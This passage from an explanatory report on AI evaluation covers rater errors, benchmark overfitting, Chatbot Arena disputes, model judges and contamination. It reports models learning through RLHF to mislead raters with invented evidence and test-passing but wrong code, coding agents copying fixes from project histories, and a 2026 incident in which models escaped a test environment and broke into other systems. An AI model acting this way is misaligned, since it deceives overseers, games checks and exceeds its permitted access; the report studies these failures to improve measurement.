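The testers' doubts were justified but vague. Those who worried about tone had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and in its account OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against relying on quick user ratings than for the accuracy of expert impressions. OpenAI also planned an optional early test in which volunteers would give direct feedback, which could capture more than a thumbs-up can.

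### Work that raters can't check

Raters have the most trouble when checking the work takes more skill or time than they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

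The raters judged the models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried rewards from two models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on careful judgments of similar reading answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train such a model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

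| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval, points | Rater errors before | Rater errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading | Based on careful judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The raters approved more answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one case, the raters did worse than chance. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Some of the programs also became harder to read.

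The first column shows that raters already misjudged about three in ten programs and four in ten reading answers before RLHF. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and raters had strict time limits, so these rates don't apply directly to current models or to careful expert review. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to find.

### Ways to improve human judgments

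Giving raters more time helps in some cases. Wen and colleagues could identify the raters' mistakes only because other people had done the work slowly. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each reading question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests written without time pressure. This supports the claim that human judgment can be a gold standard, but only for slow, pooled judgment, not for three-minute ratings. However, in a study described in the 2023 review of human feedback, people looking for errors in summaries missed more than half of the critical ones even with no time limit.

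Adding raters helps only if they are usually right, because it reduces random mistakes but makes shared ones more consistent. Suppose three raters judge each output independently and the majority decides. If each is right 68.7% of the time, as Wen's programmers were when judging the model's output before RLHF, the majority is right about 77% of the time. If each is right only 41.5% of the time, as in the worst reading result, the majority is right about 37% of the time.

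Tools also have to suit the likely errors. The student programmers could run the code they were judging, but a few simple tests did not reveal mistakes on unusual inputs. A larger set of tests, written in advance by people who know where such programs fail, would catch more of these mistakes. Much of the grading would then be automatic, and the human skill would go into writing the tests.

Experts are most useful when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a mathematical proof is sound. They have less of an advantage on matters of taste, as the frequent disagreements between MultiPref's experts suggest. In those cases, developers may learn more from people who resemble their users, provided the developers record each person's verdict separately and don't treat disagreement as error.

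Results are more stable over time when raters compare answers instead of scoring them, as the Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 show. But raters still favour long answers, and a comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking raters each time which answer they prefer and then whether each answer is acceptable. A developer could use the preferences to choose between two checkpoints, and the acceptability judgments, corrected with fixed reference models, to decide whether either is ready for release.

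## Tuning a model to win, on tests and on human votes

Developers can also weaken a measure by using it to choose between versions of a model. Each choice favours whatever raises the score, which may be real ability, luck or a habit that suits one test. Developers can gain unearned advantages on both benchmarks and public votes, although votes seem harder to exploit because voters keep asking new questions and there is no answer key to learn.

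### Reusing one test set

A model overfits a test when it does better on the test's own questions than on new questions of the same kind. This can happen without contamination, because every score a developer sees reveals a little about the answers.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller and colleagues, gives two estimates of the error that reusing a test set can cause. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the largest error among the scores grows roughly like √(log(k)/n), so testing 10,000 models instead of 100 makes it only 1.4 times as large. If the developer chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n) in the worst case, and the same increase in models makes it ten times as large.

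Suppose a developer submits several sets of random guesses to a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions, so every entry has a true accuracy of 50%. Reporting only the best entry gains a few points by luck. The developer can gain much more by using all the scores. Reversing every answer in the entries that scored below 50% makes each entry right slightly more than half the time on these 500 questions, and the developer then submits the majority answer to each question.

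| Entries of random guesses | Score of the best entry | Score of the majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |

On new questions, the majority answers would still be right only half the time.

Real developers seldom come close to this worst case. Model rankings held on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 public competitions. One reason, according to Mania and colleagues, is that developers mostly test similar models, so each new model has little chance of scoring higher by luck alone. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

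ImageNet's size also protected it. By the standard calculation, developers could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance on 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a single score of 75% has a margin of error of nearly four points.

Developers often use the same questions to choose a version of a model and to report its score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives the example of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Its developers kept the checkpoint that scored best on a set of questions and reported its score on the same set.

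AI agents can now run this cycle of testing and choosing on their own. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a training program and check the results on a fixed validation set. A second agent summarised the winning method in as few as 32 tokens, and a third built a model from that summary without seeing the validation set. Across eight datasets, the third agent largely matched the first one's results. A summary that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation data, so most of the gains must have come from sound general choices.

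When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The difference vanished when a fresh agent worked from a short summary. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a similar failure on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One automatic method for improving agents made strong gains on the first set of tasks, but these gains carried over weakly or not at all to new tasks.

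One defence is to reveal less about how each entry scored. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues went further and told the agent only whether each model had improved on the best so far. Their agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, this rule guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the first recorded score is within 2.4 points of the true score and the seventh within 4.7.

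### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard is usually a little too high, even if nobody has tuned a model to win, because the model in first place tends to be lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each subset, and measuring how far each winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size.

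On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The 500 tasks could not reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group. The same upward bias affects private benchmarks, because it comes from the limited number of questions, not from anyone having seen them.

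### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of question without seeing the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". A developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text or, less obviously, choose a data blend by its benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. The researchers do not consider this cheating, and some developers describe it openly. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top tenth of the text.

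Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than earlier ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The average gap fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer models had apparently scored higher because they were better prepared for the tests rather than because they made better use of computation.

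To test this remedy, the researchers gave the practice to copies of the older models. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the real gap between old and new models. When the copies and the originals then received the same further practice, the difference disappeared.

Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. On HellaSwag and ARC, a school science test, newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer. The newer models did have an advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Models that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

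Giving models equal practice is easy only when outsiders can train them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer version of the method that needs no separate practice set. This version also made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more alike, but it still requires access to the model's parameters or the developer's cooperation.

Using many tasks offers some protection, though less than it seems. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proves that finding the best set of tasks to train for is NP-hard under two common ways of combining results, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But a developer can rise a few places without finding the best set, and sometimes without any training. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that a favourable prompt alone lifted one model from fifth place to third on a benchmark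 for embedding models that lets developers supply their own prompts.

### Copying solutions from project histories

Coding agents can raise their scores more directly. If a software project's history includes the fix for a task, an agent that can read that history may copy the fix instead of solving the problem.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of such copying and replaced it with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Copying can't explain the whole change in scores, because DeepSWE also has different tasks and its own grading faults.

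Scale AI's repair of SWE-Bench Pro gives a better idea of how much copying raises scores. The model that had copied fixes on 351 tasks still solved 237 of them without access to GitHub, so only about a third of its passes on those tasks seem to have depended on copying.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena has no fixed answers to copy, but developers can still choose which models to enter. In April 2025, researchers from Cohere, Ai2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions criticised how the site was run in a paper called *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed public votes and rankings, contests they sampled from the site between January and March 2025, and about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models. Several of the researchers had entered their own models, and they began the study after noticing that one of these appeared in fewer contests than commercial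 rivals did.

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and published a score only for the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images.

Llama 4 then caused its own scandal because the version that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*), so anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model.

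The researchers also found that large companies received far more data from the site. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

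Access to the prompts is valuable because some are repeated. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. A model judge then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The version trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the one with 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The two versions had almost the same MMLU scores (66.5% and 65.9%), so the Chatbot Arena data had not made the model better in general.

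### Chatbot Arena's reply

The site's operators answered the main claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more. | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive. |
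| Two identical models received substantially different scores. | Their confidence intervals overlap. |
| Large companies get preferential treatment in private testing. | Any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Cohere had nine tested in early 2025. |
| The policy on private testing was unstated. | It had been public since 1 March 2024. |
| Open-source models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. | Open models make up 40.9%, including downloadable ones such as Llama and Gemma. |
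| Training on the site's data can improve performance there by 112%. | The experiment used ArenaHard and a model judge, with no human votes. |
| Some companies' models appear much more often. | The site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. |

LMArena is right about the simulation. The researchers chose how much the variants' scores would differ, and their paper reports incompatible gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena is also right that the 112% gain was not measured in human votes, though ArenaHard rankings closely follow those on the site. The dispute over open models is largely about which models count as open.

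LMArena's reply on equal access is weaker. The researchers say they had to ask LMArena, in late 2024, to learn that some companies were testing several variants. Four of Cohere's private entries were part of the researchers' experiment. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, so the existing policy had presumably not made this clear.

Both sides have a point about the identical models. Their scores were 1069 and 1052, a difference well within the margin of error. But four other models ranked between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Willison complained that LMArena's first responses didn't address this problem. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants a company had tested and how the rejected ones had scored.

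LMArena announced that it would clearly mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received another 2,000 votes. Previously, it had announced scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing.

### The best of 27 variants

With 27 variants to choose from, Meta could get an inflated top score by luck alone. Suppose all 27 are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high.

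With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, so the chosen variant would appear about 13 points better than it is. LMArena's own estimate is similar, at 11 points for 50 tests. Thirteen points could raise a model about four places, because the leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

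LMArena is also right that new votes reduce the error. If the released model keeps its first 3,000 votes and receives 3,000 more, the expected excess falls to about 6 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is just over 1 point. But the company may have announced its launch-day rank by then.

Variants usually differ in quality too, and choosing the best one is an ordinary part of development. LMArena considers helping companies do this a benefit of the site. The chosen variant will be whichever best suits the site's voters, including their taste for longer answers, so its rise in the ranking may exceed any improvement that other users notice.

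Even without private testing, a company can benefit from luck by publicly entering several nearly identical models. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy gets its own random set of votes, and they prove that it can help even when every voter is honest. They propose asking each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest score among them. An extra copy then offers almost no advantage, and honest rankings from the companies make the leaderboard more accurate.

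### Manipulated votes and fragile rankings

Dishonest voters can also change the results of preference leaderboards, a danger that fixed benchmarks largely avoid. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 past Chatbot Arena votes for 55 models to simulate several kinds of manipulation, involving votes, prompts and the choice of models entered. Each kind could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of two lifted one model by 45. Most models moved much less, and the combination raised only nine models by more than ten places.

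Moving up only two or three places took fewer votes, often less than 2% of the total. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the total, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes on Chatbot Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate the live site, and their main results assume that manipulators can identify the anonymous models. Leaderboards already try to detect automated voting, but the researchers know of no existing protection against skewed prompts or strategically chosen entries.

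The top-ranked model can change even without a large voting campaign. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three particular votes out of 57,477 changed the top model on one Chatbot Arena dataset. Random changes of similar size barely affected the ranking. On MT-Bench, changing the top model took reversing 46 of 3,355 votes (1.4%).

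If a model's lead depends on three votes, it was nearly tied with its rival to begin with. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to hold after allowing for the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. If a leaderboard treated such close models as tied, its order would be harder to change, but Hays and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena did not allow tied ranks in March 2026.

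### Private expert panels

A private panel of experts avoids much of this. Outsiders can't cast votes or enter extra models, and a developer who doesn't know the prompts can't train for them. But outsiders also can't check the results. Readers of Microsoft's comparison with Sonnet 4.6 have to trust the company's choice of prompts and raters, and they don't know whether it ran other comparisons that turned out worse.

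A developer can also overfit to its own panel. Suppose it compares 27 variants with a rival, collecting 1,200 judgments on each, and every variant's true win rate is 50%. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the highest-scoring variant would be expected to win about 53% of its comparisons by chance. That is a larger lead than MAI-Thinking-1 had over Sonnet, excluding ties.

The developer can remove this error by testing the chosen variant again with new prompts and new raters, and reporting only the second result. At ten minutes per judgment, this would take another 200 hours. The second test would not reveal that the variant had learned to exploit a weakness the new raters share, such as failing to check plausible evidence. Outside experts could look for such faults if the developer released a sample of the prompts and answers after the test, but the developer could not then reuse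 those prompts in a private test.

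## Using a model in place of the human judge

Many developers now use a model judge instead of human raters. It can assess answers that no answer key covers, such as essays or advice, and runs about as quickly as a benchmark. Raters' wages for 4,900 side-by-side comparisons, enough to detect a 52% preference, would be about $41,000. If a model judge uses 4,000 tokens per comparison, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the same comparisons would cost about $200, so a developer could repeat them for every checkpoint. The judge offers human-like judgment at a benchmark's price, as supporters argue, only if it usually reaches the same verdicts as the people it replaces.

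### Choosing, scoring and checking

To have a judge choose between two answers, a developer writes a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and both answers. The judge replies with a verdict or with the probability that each answer is better. The order of the answers can sway the judge, so the developer usually swaps them, asks again and averages the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this method to test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. If a model gives a proposal a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 48% when it comes second, the average is 59%, so the model is counted as choosing that proposal.

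A judge can also score one answer at a time. This takes less work when there are many candidates, because 27 candidates need only 27 sets of scores but form 351 pairs. Scores on a short scale often tie, so when Baig and colleagues tried this method, they asked for scores from 1 to 5 with two decimal places. They counted the proposal with the higher score as the model's choice.

Developers can also have a model judge check answers against rubrics written by experts. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), doctors wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. In one conversation, a user has found a neighbour on the floor, unresponsive but breathing. To meet one rubric item, the answer must list steps that begin with calling the emergency services. The judge receives the conversation, the answer and this item, and decides only whether the answer meets the item. An answer that mentions an ambulance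 after four other steps should fail, even if the rest of its advice is sound.

A program then adds up the points. Suppose a rubric has two items worth 10 and 5 points and a penalty of 6 points for a dangerous suggestion. An answer that meets both items but makes the dangerous suggestion gets 9 of 15 points, or 60%. The doctors write the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to every later checkpoint.

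### What agreement with people means

Developers validate a model judge by collecting human verdicts on a sample of outputs and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. A high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that the judge can detect failures. If people pass 90% of the outputs, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but detects no failures.

How often people agree with one another also matters. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of pairs. A perfect judge would agree with a rater 85% of the time, while a judge that was right 80% of the time, and so almost as accurate as the raters, would agree with a rater only 71% of the time.

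In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, on votes with a clear winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. That 85% would be disappointing on a task where people agreed with one another 95% of the time. The agreement rate also depends on which people the developer asks, since Jha's three judges all agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts.

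### Order, wording and the judge's own answers

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders cancels a steady preference for whichever proposal comes first, though it requires judging each pair twice. Averaging doesn't make an unreliable judge reliable, since the models whose probabilities changed most still tended to do worse on the test.

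The wording of the instructions can matter even more. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to tell sound research proposals from unsound ones and compared their verdicts with those of experts. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. If 70% of the proposals were sound, the judge would approve about 98% of all proposals with the first prompt and 65% with the second. A developer who changed the prompt between two checkpoints could mistake this drop in approvals for a decline in quality.

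Newer models are sensitive to instructions too. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 46% of the time without the experts' scoring guide and 60% with it. Adding examples of the experts' verdicts raised Kimi K3's agreement from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Changing the output format had less effect on Fable 5, whose agreement was 60% when it chose between two proposals and 58% when it scored them one at a time.

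A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. Such a bias would matter most when a developer uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's. Using another company's model as the judge reduces the risk, unless that company's models are also in the comparison.

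### Votes on data analysis

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) compared current model judges with people on long pieces of work. Users of the DSArena site upload a dataset and a question, and two models each produce a complete analysis, usually a report with charts, tables and code. The users choose the better analysis without knowing which model wrote it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

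The researchers gave 500 of these pairs to three model judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users on 66.2% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Only one user voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed with the first. The judges are close to human level if users agree with one another 70% of the time, but far below it if they agree 90% of the time.

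The disagreements followed a pattern. The table shows how often users and judges chose the analysis that had more of a given feature or finished sooner.

| Feature | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |

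Users gave more weight to charts, while the judges' explanations emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In 37 pairs of reports, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 78.4% for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

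This result may not show that the judges are less swayed by attractive presentation than people are. The judges' own verdicts determined which report counted as more correct, so it isn't surprising that they usually chose it. No independent expert checked the statistics. With only 37 cases, the users' 40.5% is also compatible with an even split.

In one example, a user chose a report on survival data that had stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other report. Two praised that report for accounting for people whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and for not treating a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. These are sound reasons that a user without statistical training could easily miss. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that rewards every caveat may undervalue a report that explains its main finding clearly.

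Replacing users with model judges also changed the ranking of the models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the users' ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with Claude Sonnet 5.5's, 0.54 with MiMo V2.6 Pro's and 0.46 with GPT-5.6 Luna's. Some of the difference is due to chance, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons on average, so even two rankings from separate sets of 500 human votes wouldn't match perfectly. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the 12 competing models, and the researchers did not test whether it favoured its own reports.

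### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, the experts often disagreed with each other. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

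Before the discussions, researchers agreed with a colleague's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark uses only those confident preferences where the two scores differed by at least two points, and it includes each proposal at most ten times. On the resulting 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

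They had to estimate this figure because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, they compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. The other 18 did not differ significantly from guessing. The 60% is weak evidence of skill. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, so if 19 models guessed independently, the best score would average about 60%. However, luck is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5 because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

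Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on this test, even though they are among the leading models on agent benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Part of the models' trouble came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The researchers and the models had the same instructions, which said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the question seemed to drive 42% of the models' verdicts, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, Fable 5 was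 right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs.

Unlike the models, the researchers could talk to a colleague and correct a misreading. Their judgments were still fairly quick, since they had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

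Low agreement with these researchers also doesn't prove that a model has poor judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A developer who wants to predict experts' opinions needs the kind of evidence in *TASTE*, but one who wants good research decisions should measure outcomes where possible.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can still use an inaccurate judge by measuring its error on a small human sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On 400 similar outputs, the judge passes 78% and people pass 71%, so the judge is too lenient by 7 points. The corrected estimate is

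80% − (78% − 71%) = 73%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The same sum can be written as 71% + (80% − 78%), where 71% is the estimate from people's verdicts on the sample alone and the difference in parentheses is what the judge adds. The judge passed 80% of the full set but only 78% of the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse outputs, so the estimate rises by two points to 73%.

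People can estimate the pass rate from a sample without labelling the other 10,000 outputs, and the judge reduces the size of the sample they need. The reduction depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs. Without the judge, an estimate from people's verdicts on 400 outputs has a standard error of 2.3 points. The table shows the effect of adding the judge's verdicts, assuming the judge is 7 points too lenient in each case.

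| Outputs on which judge and people disagree | Standard error of corrected estimate | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 points | 900 |
| 15% | 1.9 points | 540 |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 330 |

At ten minutes per label, the judge in the second row saves about 23 hours of work. The judge in the last row makes the estimate worse than the 400 human labels alone. The developer can prevent this by giving the judge's part of the sum less weight, but then a weak judge adds very little. When preferences are evenly divided, a judge that agrees with people 67% of the time, as in *DSArena*, would save at most about 11% of the human votes, and one that agrees 60% of the time would save about 4%. The judge may still help the developer find particular failures among the 10,000 outputs, which a small sample can't do.

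The correction works only if the 400 outputs are a random sample of the same kind of work, and if the judge and its prompt stay the same throughout. People should give their verdicts before seeing the judge's, because seeing it may influence theirs. If people share a mistake, such as passing convincing but wrong answers, the corrected estimate will contain it.

The judge's error can also change when the model changes. Suppose the developer trains the next checkpoint to score well with the judge, and the amount by which the judge overestimates the human pass rate grows from 7 points to 12. If the judge now passes 85% of outputs, subtracting the old 7 points gives 78%, an apparent gain of 5 points, although people would still pass only 73%. To compare the two checkpoints this way, the developer needs human ratings for a sample of outputs from each.

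## New kinds of test meant to stay reliable

Checking a model judge against people makes the grading more accurate, but it doesn't help if the model being tested has already seen the questions. Benchmark builders have tried to solve that problem with new questions, secret questions, altered questions and methods that suppress what a model has memorized. Others have people grade realistic work, or want developers to publish more about how they arrived at each score.

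### Which repair stops which leak

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which fixes fail to stop it. They define contamination more broadly than usual, as any way a model can get information about the answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Repair that fails | Repair that can work |
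|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in the training data | – | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | A document the question's author used | Keeping the questions private | Write questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | Training data that reveals how something turned out | Checking the question's sources | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many similar questions in the training data | Writing new questions | Alter the questions and compare the scores |
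| Acquired | Something the model finds during the test | Any cleaning of the training data | Isolate the model and review what it did |

A hospital might write a private test of genetic diagnosis from published case reports. Even if no questions leak, a model trained on the reports can recall the diagnoses. Another test might require a model to work out which gene causes a disease, using only the evidence available before researchers identified the gene. A model trained after that can recall the answer without using the evidence.

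According to Angulo and colleagues, keeping a test private stops only direct contamination. Acquired contamination also depends on the run, because the same model may be able to search the web in one run and not in another. A benchmark's designers therefore can't promise that every score will be free of acquired contamination.

Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key through the break-ins or were attacking the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues note that the testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so this one incident doesn't show how often such escapes happen.

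### Fresh questions

LiveBench regularly adds recently released questions, and LiveCodeBench does the same with programming problems. LiveCodeBench also records when each problem was published, so a tester can use only problems newer than a model's training data cutoff or compare the model's scores on older and newer problems. A sudden drop in scores around that cutoff suggests that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

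New questions are useful for only a short time, because the next model may train on them. Replacing them also makes progress harder to track. If one checkpoint scores 70% on June's questions and the next scores 66% on July's, the July questions may be harder. The developer has to run the older checkpoint on the July questions to find out.

Uncheatable Eval, which Tan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses new text instead of new questions. It measures how well a model predicts the text, one token at a time. A computer could use these predictions to compress the text, since it can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. If a text has n bytes and the model gives each token t a probability pₜ, the compression rate is

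100 × (−Σ log₂ pₜ)/(8n).

The sum is the length of the compressed text in bits, and 8n is the length of the original. Lower rates are better. Suppose a sentence of 100 bytes has 20 tokens, and a model gives each of them a probability of 1/8. Each token then needs 3 bits, so the sentence shrinks from 800 bits to 60, a rate of 7.5%. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/4 would need only 40 bits, a rate of 5%.

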